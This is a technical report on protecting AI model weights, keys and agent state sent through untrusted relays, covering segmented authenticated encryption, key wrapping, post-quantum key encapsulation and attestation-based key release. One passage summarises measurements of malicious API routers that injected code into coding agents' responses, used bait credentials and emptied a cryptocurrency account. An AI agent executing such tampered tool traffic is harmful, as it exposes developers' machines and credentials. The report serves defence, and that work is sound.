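# Moving model weights and agent state through untrusted relays

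## What is moved, through whom, and what counts as exposure

The weights of an AI model, the keys that decrypt them and the saved state of running AI agents often pass through machines that their owner does not control. A relay is any machine between sender and recipient that stores or forwards the data, and it is untrusted if it may read, copy, alter, withhold or replay what passes through it. Content delivery networks, cloud storage, rented servers and services that broker access to language models can all be untrusted relays. This report covers transfers that the owner has authorised, where the adversary is the relay or an observer on the network. It does not cover hiding a transfer from the owner's own monitoring.

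### The cargo

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in training. Its size is nearly proportional to the number of weights. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, each weight takes two bytes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights and 62 GB for one with roughly 32 billion. A checkpoint meant for resuming training is larger. Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting the weights, keeps two running averages for each weight, and training software usually also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Together these take twelve bytes per weight, or about 384 GB for the 32-billion-weight model.

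Updates can also be much smaller than the model. Miahi and Belilovsky found that, at 16-bit precision, about 99% of the weights did not change between consecutive steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A sparse patch containing only the changed weights took 140 MB, while the full 7-billion-weight checkpoint took 14 GB.

*An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) specifies keys of up to 256 bits, or 32 bytes, for AES, the standard cipher for most Internet traffic. A 62 GB checkpoint is about two billion times as large as a 32-byte key, but anyone who obtains the key and a copy of the encrypted file has the whole model. The key's small size also helps the owner, who can send it by a separate route that could never carry the checkpoint.

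Agent state is what an agent needs to resume work: its transcript, memory files, tool results and credentials, and sometimes cached computation. The text alone may come to a few hundred kilobytes, while the cache can run to gigabytes. Size is a poor measure of risk, because even a small amount of agent state can grant access to systems or direct what the agent does. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a coding agent's traffic may contain file edits, shell commands and changes to the software packages a project relies on. If a line of this traffic is altered, it may run on the developer's machine.

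*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that serves as a running example. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered hardware, used machines around the world to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. A central cluster computed new weights, and remote workers used recent weights to generate answers that the cluster then trained on, so every new checkpoint had to be sent to them. Each checkpoint was a 62 GB file and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the workers, at about 590 megabits per second, through a network of relay servers called SHARDCAST. Prime Intellect treated those servers as trusted and released the finished model openly, so secrecy was not at stake. The case would be harder if the owner wanted to keep the weights private and somebody else owned the relays, though the file size and transfer time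 would be the same.

### The relays and their powers

A content delivery network keeps copies of files on servers near the people who will download them. An object store is a cloud service that stores files by name and gives them to anyone with the right permission. Both keep complete files for some time, so an operator can copy them or send out an old version in place of the new one. The relay servers in the INTELLECT-2 run worked much like a content delivery network and kept the last five checkpoints, so up to four of the files they held were genuine but out of date.

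A cloud host, which rents out the computer on which the recipient's software runs, is in a stronger position because software normally has to decrypt data before using it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for operators of protected virtual machines, lists two of the dangers: a host administrator who reads the memory of a customer's machine, and an attacker who takes unencrypted weights off the disk. The host can also cut the power or block the network.

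An API router connects an application to several companies that run language models through one account. Customers use routers for lower prices, easier payment or models that are unavailable in their region, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The router then handles their prompts, tool definitions, tool outputs, any credentials in the traffic and the actions the model requests.

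Peers are other participants in the same transfer who pass pieces along. Even a peer entitled to the content may forward a corrupted piece, and peers also learn who else is taking part. Prime Intellect decided against peer-to-peer distribution partly because it would have revealed the workers' network addresses to one another, exposing them to attacks that flood a machine with traffic.

Not every relay is untrusted. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a tier of "relay workers" to distribute weights within a training cluster, where one organisation can control every machine on the path. Problems arise when a relay is outside that control, and the things such a relay can do differ mainly in whether the recipient can notice them.

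| Power | What the relay does | What the recipient can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Read and copy | Inspects the data or keeps a duplicate | Nothing |
| Alter | Changes, adds or removes bytes | The change, given a means of checking |
| Withhold | Delays the data or never delivers it | The absence, though not whether malice or a fault caused it |
| Replay | Delivers an old, genuine version again | Nothing, unless the recipient knows which version to expect |
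| Collude | Pools data or records with other relays | Nothing |

Among the relays covered here, researchers have measured misuse in the field only for API routers. For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code into responses. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency account whose private key the researchers had let it see. The sample came from online marketplaces and public forums, so the rates are weak evidence about established operators. Routers run by honest operators can also be unsafe. The researchers set up weakly configured decoys and collected 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

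Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers and found no confirmed case of injected content in 3,332 responses. Four routers returned tool calls (requests that the agent's software perform some action) although the instructions had disabled them, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because two of the routers they caught altered traffic only under certain conditions. Such routers can pass a long series of tests that use harmless, self-contained requests, as Wu and colleagues' tests did.

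Copying is even worse for the owner. A relay can store every conversation and still return correct answers, so Wu and colleagues treated retention as something they could not measure. Since no outside test will reveal copying, the owner has to make sure in advance that the relay cannot read the data.

### The cryptographic terms

Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which cannot be read without a key. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to both encrypt and decrypt. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the recipient's public key, but decrypting requires the matching private key, which the recipient never shares. Public-key operations are slow, so systems normally use them only to establish a short symmetric key, then encrypt the data with that key. IETF's *HPKE* (2026), a draft from the body that sets Internet standards, specifies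 one way to combine the two methods.

Authenticated encryption hides data and reveals tampering, which plain encryption does not necessarily do. In McGrew's specification, it takes four inputs: the key, a nonce (a number used only once with that key), the plaintext, and optional "associated data", such as a sequence number or protocol version, which stays readable but which nobody can change unnoticed. Decryption returns either the original plaintext or a failure signal. If a relay flips one bit of the ciphertext, decryption will almost certainly fail.

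A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes from an input of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Computing a hash requires no key, so a relay that replaces the file can also compute a hash to match. The recipient must therefore get the hash from a source it trusts.

A digital signature closes that gap. The sender computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Under the usual security standard, an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages of its choice must still be unable to produce a valid signature on a new one. However, signing a file does not hide its contents.

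### Encryption on each hop and encryption from end to end

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts the connection between two machines. Suppose that a sender passes a message *m* to a recipient through one relay, with TLS on both connections. Write E(k, m) for the encryption of *m* under key *k*. The sender and the relay share a key k₁, and the relay and the recipient share a different key, k₂:

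- sender to relay: E(k₁, m)
- relay to recipient: E(k₂, m)

An eavesdropper on either line sees only ciphertext, but the relay must remove the first layer of encryption before it can apply the second, and between those two operations it holds *m* in plaintext. This is normal TLS behavior, because TLS protects data only as far as the machine at the other end of the connection, which here is the relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exposure in the API router, which by design holds the full interaction in plaintext while it handles each request.

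With end-to-end encryption the sender first encrypts the message under a key *k* that only the sender and the final recipient hold. TLS may still wrap each connection:

- sender to relay: E(k₁, E(k, m))
- relay to recipient: E(k₂, E(k, m))

The relay removes the outer layer as before and finds E(k, m), which it can store, copy and forward but not read. This protection depends on who holds *k*. An object store that encrypts its disks with its own key protects customers if a disk is stolen, but the store can still read their data.

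This arrangement suits a checkpoint, which can be stored encrypted until its recipient collects it. Requests to a language model are harder to handle this way because the provider's ordinary interface takes plaintext at the end of a TLS connection. Liu and colleagues report that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. Xie and colleagues work around the provider by ending the client's TLS connection inside an isolated part of the router's hardware. The client sends nothing until it has checked which software runs there, using attestation (signed evidence from the hardware). The operator's own machine then handles only ciphertext.

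### Five things an owner may want

End-to-end encryption keeps the content secret, which is one of five goals. The others are integrity, freshness, availability and secrecy of metadata. All five need to be considered separately because a method can achieve one and do nothing for another.

Secrecy of content means only authorised parties can read the data. A failure is permanent because the owner cannot recall a copied checkpoint. It can also happen long after the transfer, since a relay may keep the ciphertext for years and decrypt it if the key leaks.

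Integrity means the recipient either gets what the sender sent or learns that it did not. Openly published weights need integrity as much as private ones, because altered weights can change a model's behavior. Authenticated encryption provides both secrecy of content and integrity, at least for a single message.

Freshness means that the data is the current version. A worker that receives last hour's checkpoint under this hour's name will decrypt it without error, because the ciphertext is authentic. The result may be worse than wasted work for an agent, which might repeat a payment if it is restored from a state saved before it paid. Whoever designs the transfer has to add protection against replay, because McGrew leaves it outside the specification of authenticated encryption and the IETF's HPKE draft lists it under "Application Embedding and Non-Goals".

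Availability means that the data arrives at all. Cryptography does little to ensure this, so an owner who needs availability needs a second relay. In the design by Xie and colleagues, the operator can force a request to fail, though it cannot get the client to accept a tampered reply as a success. NVIDIA states that its protected machines do not defend against denial of service.

Metadata secrecy covers everything about a transfer except its content. Packt's *Record padding*, a section of a TLS textbook, explains that an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic who talks to whom, how much, how often and when. Xie and colleagues write that the operator of their router still sees the length and timing of each request and response, the rhythm at which the answer streams back, the provider's identity and network address, the pattern of retries and the number of tokens used.

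Length belongs on that list because of how cryptographers define secure encryption. The standard definition takes the form of a game. An adversary picks two messages, m₀ and m₁, *of equal length*. A challenger chooses one of them by a secret coin flip β, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, and the adversary makes a guess β′. The scheme is secure if the adversary's advantage over blind guessing,

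|Pr[β′ = β] − ½|,

is negligibly small. Without the condition on length the adversary would always win: it could submit one message of a single byte and another of 62 GB, and look at the size of the result. The definition therefore promises that ciphertexts of the same length are indistinguishable, and promises nothing about length itself. Xie and colleagues widen the condition for their own proof, which covers only pairs of requests that match in everything the operator can still observe.

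Common encryption schemes reveal the length of the plaintext. CryptoSys, which makes encryption software, notes in its manual that the ciphertext is the same length as the plaintext, with a short authentication tag added. How much an observer learns from the length depends on the number of candidates. According to *Metadata Protection Considerations for TLS Present and Future*, even the approximate number of bytes exchanged can identify one website from a small, known set. Checkpoints also come in fairly few sizes. An observer who sees 62 GB sent to a worker and guesses two bytes per weight can estimate that the model has 31 billion weights without decrypting anything.

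## Encrypting files too large for a single message

### The limits of one encryption call

Suppose the owner of the 62 GB checkpoint encrypts the whole file with a single call to keep it secret from the relays. The usual tool is AES-GCM, which runs the AES cipher in Galois/Counter Mode. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specifies this mode for NIST, the US standards institute.

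AES-GCM works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, it encrypts the nonce together with a block counter to produce 16 bytes of keystream, then XORs the keystream with the plaintext, flipping each plaintext bit where the keystream has a 1. It also computes a tag from the ciphertext, usually 16 bytes long, which the recipient checks. With the usual 12-byte nonce, the block counter has only 32 bits, so one message can hold at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits of plaintext, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB. *cipher: limit plaintext length supplied to AES-GCM*, a proposed code change on GitLab, takes this limit from the NIST standard. The 62 GB checkpoint barely fits, but a 1 TB checkpoint is almost fifteen times the limit.

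Even a file that fits in a single message is awkward to handle as one, because the tag covers the whole file. In the INTELLECT-2 run, a worker would wait 14 minutes before it could check anything. If a relay flipped a bit in the first second, the worker would detect it only at the end and have to fetch the whole file again.

Using the first decrypted bytes before checking the authentication tag would be dangerous. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so a relay that knows the file's layout could reverse the sign of a chosen weight without knowing its value. The tag protects against this only if the recipient waits for the check to succeed before using any plaintext.

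### Segments in a fixed order: STREAM

A file too large to encrypt as a single message can be split into segments, each with its own authentication tag. If the sender does nothing more, a relay can swap two segments, deliver one twice, leave one out or stop early, and every tag will still verify. Swapped segments would put weights in the wrong places, perhaps without causing an error when the model loads.

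In 2015 Hoang, Reyhanitabar, Rogaway and Vizár published a construction called STREAM that prevents such rearrangement. As Fábrega, Len and colleagues, in *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption*, describe it, the sender encrypts segment Mᵢ under the key K as

Cᵢ = Enc(K, (N, i, b), Mᵢ),

where the nonce has three parts. N is a prefix that the sender chooses once for the file, i is the number of the segment, and b is 1 for the last segment and 0 for all others. A 12-byte nonce could, for example, hold a 7-byte prefix, a 4-byte counter and a 1-byte flag. Only the prefix has to travel with the file. The recipient finds i by counting and sets b according to whether the data has ended, so it never relies on the relay for a segment's position.

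If a relay delivers segment 7 in sixth place, the recipient decrypts it with the nonce (N, 6, 0). The sender used (N, 7, 0), so the tag check fails. Duplicates and the first segment after a gap fail for the same reason. If the relay stops early, after segment 40,000, the recipient treats that segment as the last and sets b to 1, but the sender had set it to 0. Extra segments after the true end cause the opposite mismatch. A segment from yesterday's checkpoint fails because its prefix is wrong, even if its number is right. Yesterday's entire checkpoint, delivered with its own prefix, would still pass every check.

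The 62 GB checkpoint splits into 59,128 segments of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes), the last one slightly shorter. At 16 bytes each, the tags add 946,048 bytes, or about 0.0015% of the file. The worker can now check a segment about every 14 milliseconds, and if one is damaged, it fetches only that 1 MiB again. A 1 TB checkpoint needs 953,675 segments and about 15 MB of tags.

The worker may decrypt each segment as it arrives, but it cannot confirm that the file is complete until it has verified the segment with b = 1, so it should not use the checkpoint before then. Fábrega and colleagues note that truncation attacks have led to vulnerabilities elsewhere, and cite the Terrapin attack on SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines.

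With tens of thousands of segments, a sender will want to encrypt many at once on several processor cores. The original security definition for STREAM assumed that segments are encrypted and decrypted in order. Hoang and Shen later extended it to allow decryption in any order, but encryption still had to go from first to last. Fábrega and colleagues show that encryption order can matter by constructing an artificial scheme that is secure when segments are encrypted in order, but in which encrypting segment i + 1 first reveals a value that breaks the encryption if it is then used as the content of segment i. They also prove that STREAM remains secure when segments are encrypted out of order, so a sender may encrypt them in parallel.

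### Keeping nonces unique

All of this depends on never using a nonce twice with the same key. In a 2023 notice, NIST described the security of AES-GCM as depending "strongly" on this. Two messages M and M′ with the same key and nonce get the same keystream S, and anyone who holds both ciphertexts can cancel it:

C ⊕ C′ = (M ⊕ S) ⊕ (M′ ⊕ S) = M ⊕ M′.

Reusing a key and nonces would be especially revealing for checkpoints, because so few weights change between steps of reinforcement learning. If an owner encrypted two consecutive checkpoints this way, the relay could XOR the encrypted files and get zeros almost everywhere except where weights had changed. If one of the two files were a public base model, the relay could recover the private one completely.

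Reusing a nonce also breaks integrity. Two different messages encrypted under one nonce give an attacker an equation for the secret value used to compute authentication tags, and an attacker who solves it can forge tags. The essay *towards a safer footgun* calls AES-GCM "very fragile" in this respect, and notes that reuse is essentially impossible within a TLS connection. File encryption has no such safeguard. Reuse can happen if a sender crashes and restarts its counter at zero, or if two copies of a virtual machine continue from the same saved state. The damage occurs only when the data differs, so resending an unchanged segment under its old nonce is harmless because it produces the same ciphertext.

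A sender can avoid keeping a counter by drawing each 96-bit nonce at random. The chance of a repeat among q random nonces is about q²/2⁹⁷. NIST requires this chance to be at most 2⁻³², which limits a key to 2³² encryption calls. At 59,128 segments per checkpoint, one key would last for about 72,600 checkpoints, or almost two years of continuous transfers at 14 minutes each. With 4 KiB segments, it would last for 283 checkpoints, or less than three days.

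STREAM needs only one random prefix per file, but the prefix is shorter than a full nonce. With the 7-byte prefix in the example above, the chance that two files share a prefix reaches 2⁻³² after about 5,800 files under one key. A sender can avoid this problem by generating a fresh key for every file, because a repeated prefix is harmful only under the same key.

AES's 128-bit blocks also limit how much data one key can safely encrypt. Fábrega and colleagues put the limit at about 2⁴⁹ blocks for the same 2⁻³² margin, which is 9 petabytes, or about 145,000 checkpoints of 62 GB.

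NIST acknowledged in January 2025 that the limit on random nonces may force applications to change keys frequently. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) proposes a wider mode, wGCM, for a version of the cipher with 256-bit blocks. Its nonces would be 192 bits long, so the chance of a repeat would stay below 2⁻⁶⁴ even after 2⁶⁴ calls with the same key. NIST had not yet written a draft standard when it published the call.

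### Reading one segment, and committing to one key

Segments also let a recipient read part of a file. If a worker needs the byte at position 40 billion, it can divide by 1,048,576 to find that the byte is in the 38,147th segment. It can then fetch only that segment, build the nonce from the segment's number and decrypt 1 MiB instead of 40 GB.

Reading one segment proves less than reading the whole file. The tag shows that this is the right segment of the right file, but the worker has not read the end of the file, so it cannot tell whether a relay has cut it off. *floe-rs 0.1.0*, a software library for random-access encryption, carries a warning that its random-access functions do not directly protect against truncation.

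The library implements FLOE, which Fábrega and colleagues designed with Snowflake, a cloud data company. Snowflake had ruled out STREAM because many customers require products that comply with FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. The standard allows only certain ways of choosing nonces, which do not include STREAM's structured nonce. Many approved modules also generate a random nonce themselves and do not let the caller supply one.

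FLOE therefore moves the position out of the nonce. It first derives a header tag and a message key from the owner's key, a nonce for the file and optional associated data. It derives the segment keys from the message key, with a new key after every 2ʳ segments, where r is a setting. It then encrypts each segment with a random nonce and puts its number and last-segment flag in the associated data. If a relay moves or drops a segment, decryption still fails, because the recipient supplies the expected number and flag. Each segment carries its nonce, a 4-byte header and its tag, which add 32 bytes per segment, or 1.9 MB for the 62 GB checkpoint.

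Changing segment keys periodically increases the amount of data that one owner's key can protect. Fábrega and colleagues calculate that, with 1 MB segments and a new segment key every 2²⁰ segments, an owner's key can protect about 2⁶⁵ bytes before an attacker's advantage exceeds 2⁻³². Plain AES-GCM with random nonces and 1 MB segments reaches its limit at about 2⁵² bytes.

Encryption speed depends on the segment size and how many segments share a key. Fábrega and colleagues encrypted a 1 GB message on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro chip. With 4 KB segments and a fresh key for each, the program derived 262,144 keys, and throughput fell noticeably. Sharing each key among 32 segments reduced the number to 8,192, and deriving them took little time compared with the encryption itself. A checkpoint split into 1 MiB segments needs few keys even if each segment has its own.

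FLOE's header tag provides key commitment, meaning that a ciphertext decrypts successfully under only one key. AES-GCM lacks this property, so someone who knows two keys can construct a single ciphertext that passes the tag check under both and yields different plaintexts. Fábrega and colleagues show that STREAM has the same weakness when it runs on AES-GCM. FLOE avoids this because its header tag depends on the key, and finding two keys with the same header tag would require a collision in the function that computes it.

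A lack of key commitment matters when the recipients do not fully trust the sender, but a relay without any key cannot exploit it. A dishonest developer could give an auditor and a customer the same encrypted file, with matching hashes, but different keys that decrypt it to different contents. The developer could not choose both plaintexts freely, because fixing a block under one key also determines it under the other. However, a file format that tolerates stretches of meaningless data might leave enough room to make both plaintexts usable.

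An owner may also want to replace a single segment without encrypting the whole file again. This would be a mistake under STREAM, because the new content would get the old segment's nonce. *Random-Access Authenticated Encryption* (Sullivan, 2026), an Internet-Draft, defines a general interface for encrypting segments in any order and a family of schemes called SEAL. The first version of the draft, from March 2026, included replacement of single segments and an "accumulator" that binds the tags of all segments together. Without such a binding, a relay could serve an old version of segment 12 among newer neighbours, because the old version is still authentic for its position.

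Replacing only the changed segments would save little when updating a checkpoint during reinforcement learning. A 1 MiB segment holds 524,288 two-byte weights. If 1% of the weights change and they are scattered through the file, each segment contains about 5,200 changed weights, so the owner would have to replace practically every segment, whereas a sparse patch would contain only the changed weights and their positions.

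### Data keys and wrapping keys

The key that encrypts the file still has to reach the recipient. Owners usually handle this with two layers. The sender generates a random data key k for the file, encrypts the file with it, and then encrypts k itself under a wrapping key w:

- the file: Enc(k, file)
- the wrapped key: Enc(w, k)

With AES-GCM, a wrapped 32-byte key takes 60 bytes, including its nonce and tag. The sender can send it through the same relay as the encrypted file, since neither is readable without w.

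Using a new data key for each checkpoint resets the nonce count to zero, so the limit on random nonces applies to each file separately. The owner can also send a 62 GB checkpoint to a hundred workers with different wrapping keys by encrypting the file once and wrapping its data key a hundred times, which adds 6 KB in total. To replace a wrapping key, the owner rewraps the data key without encrypting the file again.

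Replacing the wrapping key does not revoke access for anyone who has already unwrapped the data key. A relay may also have kept the old wrapped copy of the data key, which the old wrapping key still opens. If the old wrapping key has leaked, the owner has to encrypt the file again under a new data key, but this does not protect copies already distributed.

### CryptoTensors: encryption inside a model file

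*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the two layers to Safetensors, a standard format for model weights that the AI company Hugging Face introduced and many open models use. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of every tensor (an array of weights, such as one matrix of one layer). The raw numbers follow. Software can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs, which is called lazy loading. Encrypting the entire file would hide the header, and the recipient would have to decrypt everything before using any of it.

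CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts the tensors separately. The sender chooses which tensors to protect, and the software then does the following:

1. It generates a random data key for each chosen tensor and encrypts the tensor, for example with AES-GCM and a 256-bit key.
2. It wraps each data key with a master key.
3. It stores the wrapped keys, nonces and tags in the header, together with the rules for access and the addresses from which to fetch the master key and the key for checking signatures.
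4. It signs the header.

AES-GCM ciphertext has the same length as the plaintext, and the nonces and tags are stored in the header, so every tensor keeps its size and its place in the data. Ordinary Safetensors software can open the file, although the encrypted tensors will contain meaningless numbers. A relay can also read the model's structure from the header.

To load a protected file, the recipient's software verifies the signature and checks the local access rules, which may concern the device or its attestation report. It then obtains the master key. If the key is on a remote server, the software sends the header and its measurements of the machine, and the server checks the signature and its own rules before it responds. The software decrypts each tensor when a program first requests it and keeps the plaintext in memory for reuse.

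The signed header serves the same purpose as STREAM's counter and flag. It lists every tensor and contains the tag of each encrypted one, so a relay cannot swap two of them or remove one unnoticed. However, each tensor is a single AES-GCM message, so the recipient needs the whole tensor to check the tag, even if it wants only one row. At INTELLECT-2's transfer rate, the largest tensor that Zhu and colleagues profile, about 300 MiB, takes roughly four seconds to arrive, compared with 14 milliseconds for a 1 MiB segment.

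The signature also has a weak point, because the software finds the signing key through information in the header it is about to verify. A relay could replace the entire file, including that information, with its own validly signed file. The recipient therefore has to know in advance whose signature to accept, for instance by requiring a certificate from an authority it already trusts.

### What the encryption costs

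Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on a server with 512 GB of memory and a 7,200-rpm hard disk. They averaged 20 runs for saving and reading files. They also loaded the models into Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, using hardware accelerators for the computation. The table gives their results for the 32-billion-parameter model with every tensor encrypted. PyTorch and NumPy are numerical software libraries.

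| Measurement | Safetensors | CryptoTensors, encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to disk, PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Reading all tensors, NumPy | 41.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Reading all tensors, PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95.3 s |
| Peak memory while reading, PyTorch | 60 GiB | 181 GiB |
| Loading into Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| Loading into vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |
| Generating text in Transformers | 10.3 tokens/s | 10.4 tokens/s |

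Encryption barely increases the file size, adding about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for the 707 tensors of the largest model. Once a model is in memory, its speed stays within a few percent of the baseline.

Encryption mainly slows loading. Across the six models, encrypted files took between 6 and 20 times as long to load into vLLM, which is worse than the average slowdown of about eight times that Zhu and colleagues report in their text. The table also shows a sixtyfold gap for PyTorch, but there the unencrypted baseline reads more than 60 GB in 1.6 seconds. That is about 40 GB per second, far faster than any hard disk, so the operating system must already have held the file in memory. The relative gap is smaller when the data comes from a real disk or over a network, because the baseline is slower.

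Cryptography accounts for little of the extra time. For the 300 MiB tensor, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and nearly all the rest went to copying the data and converting it for Python. At that rate, decrypting 62 GB would take about 11 seconds. The measured overhead therefore mostly reflects redundant copies in the prototype, which Zhu and colleagues plan to remove.

They call loading a one-time step, which is fair for a server that runs one model for weeks. But a worker in a reinforcement-learning run loads new checkpoints repeatedly. With the current software, each load would take about 90 to 100 extra seconds, on top of a 14-minute transfer.

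Encrypting only some tensors is faster than encrypting all of them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, encrypting a random tenth of the tensors made saving take about 5% longer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that owners could protect only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, and cite earlier findings that a small fraction of weights accounts for much of a model's ability. They measured time and memory but did not test how much of the model an attacker could use or reconstruct from the unencrypted tensors. A relay could also alter those tensors unnoticed, because the signature covers the header and the format stores tags only for encrypted tensors.

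### The trusted key service

The design assumes a trustworthy key service. Zhu and colleagues consider an attacker who has the complete file but no keys, and they treat protecting the service and distributing keys as out of scope. They describe how the software would request a key from a remote service, but leave demonstrating the complete system to future work.

In CryptoTensors, the service releases the master key itself, which decrypts every data key wrapped under it. If an owner uses one master key for several models, a recipient of one model can decrypt them all. Each model, and preferably each release, should therefore have its own master key.

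The local access rules offer little protection against a dishonest host, because the host can modify the software that checks them. The key service's rules are harder to evade, but only if the service can verify what the requesting machine is running. After the service releases the key, the decrypted weights are in the machine's ordinary memory, where a host administrator can read them unless the hardware prevents it.

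## Giving the key only to the intended machine

An owner who shares no wrapping key with the recipient can encrypt the data key to the recipient's public key. The relays cannot read the data key, but the owner still does not know what software the recipient runs or who can read that machine's memory. Some key services therefore require signed evidence from the recipient's hardware before they release a key.

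### Encrypting a data key to a public key

A common method is HPKE, which Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues specified in *Hybrid Public Key Encryption* (2022), also known as RFC 9180. It usually relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Starting from a fixed point G, anyone can compute a multiple rG, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from rG to r. The recipient keeps r as its private key and publishes R = rG. The sender then does the following:

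1. It picks a random number e for this message only and computes E = eG.
2. It computes eR and derives a symmetric key and a nonce from it.
3. It encrypts the data key with that symmetric key, using authenticated encryption, and sends the result together with E.

The recipient computes rE, which equals eR because both are erG, and derives the same symmetric key. A relay sees R and E but cannot compute erG from them. With X25519, a widely used curve, the package is 80 bytes: 32 for E, 32 for the encrypted data key and 16 for the tag.

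Both sides can also include context, such as the model's name and version, when they derive the key. If a relay delivers the package for version 11 when the recipient expects version 12, the derived keys differ and decryption fails.

HPKE's basic mode does not authenticate the sender, so a relay could replace both the checkpoint and its wrapped key with its own. The owner has to sign the package to prevent this. The owner also needs to get R from a trusted source, because a relay that substitutes its own public key for R can decrypt the data key. If r leaks, anyone who obtains it can open every package encrypted to R. The recipient can limit that damage by creating a new key pair for each transfer and deleting the private key afterwards.

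### Recorded traffic and quantum computers

A relay that keeps the encrypted checkpoint and the 80-byte package needs only r to decrypt the checkpoint. A large enough quantum computer could calculate r from R with Shor's algorithm (1994). No publicly known machine can do this yet, but a relay can store the files until one can. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists this as a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack.

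The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years before the owner changes its encryption, and z the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. Some of the data will be exposed too early if

x + y > z.

If weights must stay secret for ten years and replacing the vulnerable public-key methods takes three, the owner is safe only if a quantum computer that can break those methods is at least thirteen years away. Nobody knows how far away it is, although a draft NIST plan from 2024 would end the use of those methods after 2035.

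It is debatable whether x is that large for weights. A model's commercial value may be gone in two years, once better models are cheaply available. But a model that can help design a weapon keeps that ability, and weights can contain private training data that the model memorised. The safer method adds only about a kilobyte per package, so the owner has little reason to risk assuming that x is short.

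That method is ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024. It relies on equations with small errors in them, which no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The recipient publishes a table of numbers A and the vector t = As + d, where s is secret and d is small random noise. The sender chooses a small random vector w and noise d₁ and d₂, encodes random secret bits as c (each bit becomes either zero or a large number), and sends

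a = Aᵀw + d₁ and b = tᵀw + d₂ + c.

The recipient computes b − sᵀa, which cancels the large terms and leaves c + (dᵀw + d₂ − sᵀd₁). The bracketed terms are small, so rounding recovers c, and both sides derive a key from those bits. Without s, the large terms do not cancel.

HPKE lets designers replace its key-encapsulation step. They often combine ML-KEM with X25519 so that an attacker has to break both. With the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes, the package carrying the encrypted key grows from 80 to 1,168 bytes. The checkpoint's own encryption can stay the same because the best known quantum attack on AES-256 would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

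Protecting signatures is less urgent than protecting data keys. A data key recorded in 2026 can still be useful to an attacker in 2040, but forging a signature by then would be too late to make a key service release the key in 2026.

### From measurement to key

Encrypting to a public key does not protect the private key or the decrypted weights in a rented server's memory. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the host's operator from reading its memory. It can also produce signed evidence called attestation.

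The evidence depends on a measurement, which is a chain of hashes. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next component before running it and updates a protected value M:

M ← H(M ∥ H(component)),

where ∥ means joining two strings. A change to any component, or to their order, gives a different M. Software that runs later cannot set M back to an earlier value without restarting the machine.

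NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* applies this to a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual computer that runs inside a trusted execution environment. The process has the following steps:

1. The owner builds and signs the machine's software image, encrypts the weights, and gives the key service the key and the conditions for releasing it.
2. The host's operator sets up the hardware, switches the GPU (the processor that will run the model) to its confidential mode, and starts the image.
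3. A verifier sends a fresh nonce. Software inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU, along with the measurements, all tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and an unapproved GPU state.
5. The key service checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
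6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The encrypted weights can arrive by any route and at any point before the last step. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access plaintext weights, prompts, responses or KV cache to be inside the attested area. This requirement covers the cached computation in an agent's state as well as the model.

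Pattern Labs and Anthropic specify how the key reaches the right machine. The protected program generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key P in the signed evidence. In simplified form, where h is the hardware's private signing key and n is the nonce, the exchange is:

- machine to key service: Sign(h, (M, n, P))
- key service to machine: Enc(P, k)

Only the program that holds the matching private key can recover the data key k. On current AMD and Intel processors, the evidence has only 64 bytes of space for data the program supplies, so software puts a hash of the public key P there and sends P separately. This also works when P is a post-quantum key larger than a kilobyte.

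If the owner has wrapped the data key, the machine sends the wrapped copy along with its evidence. The key service unwraps the data key and encrypts it to P, so the wrapping key never leaves the service, whereas CryptoTensors hands over its master key.

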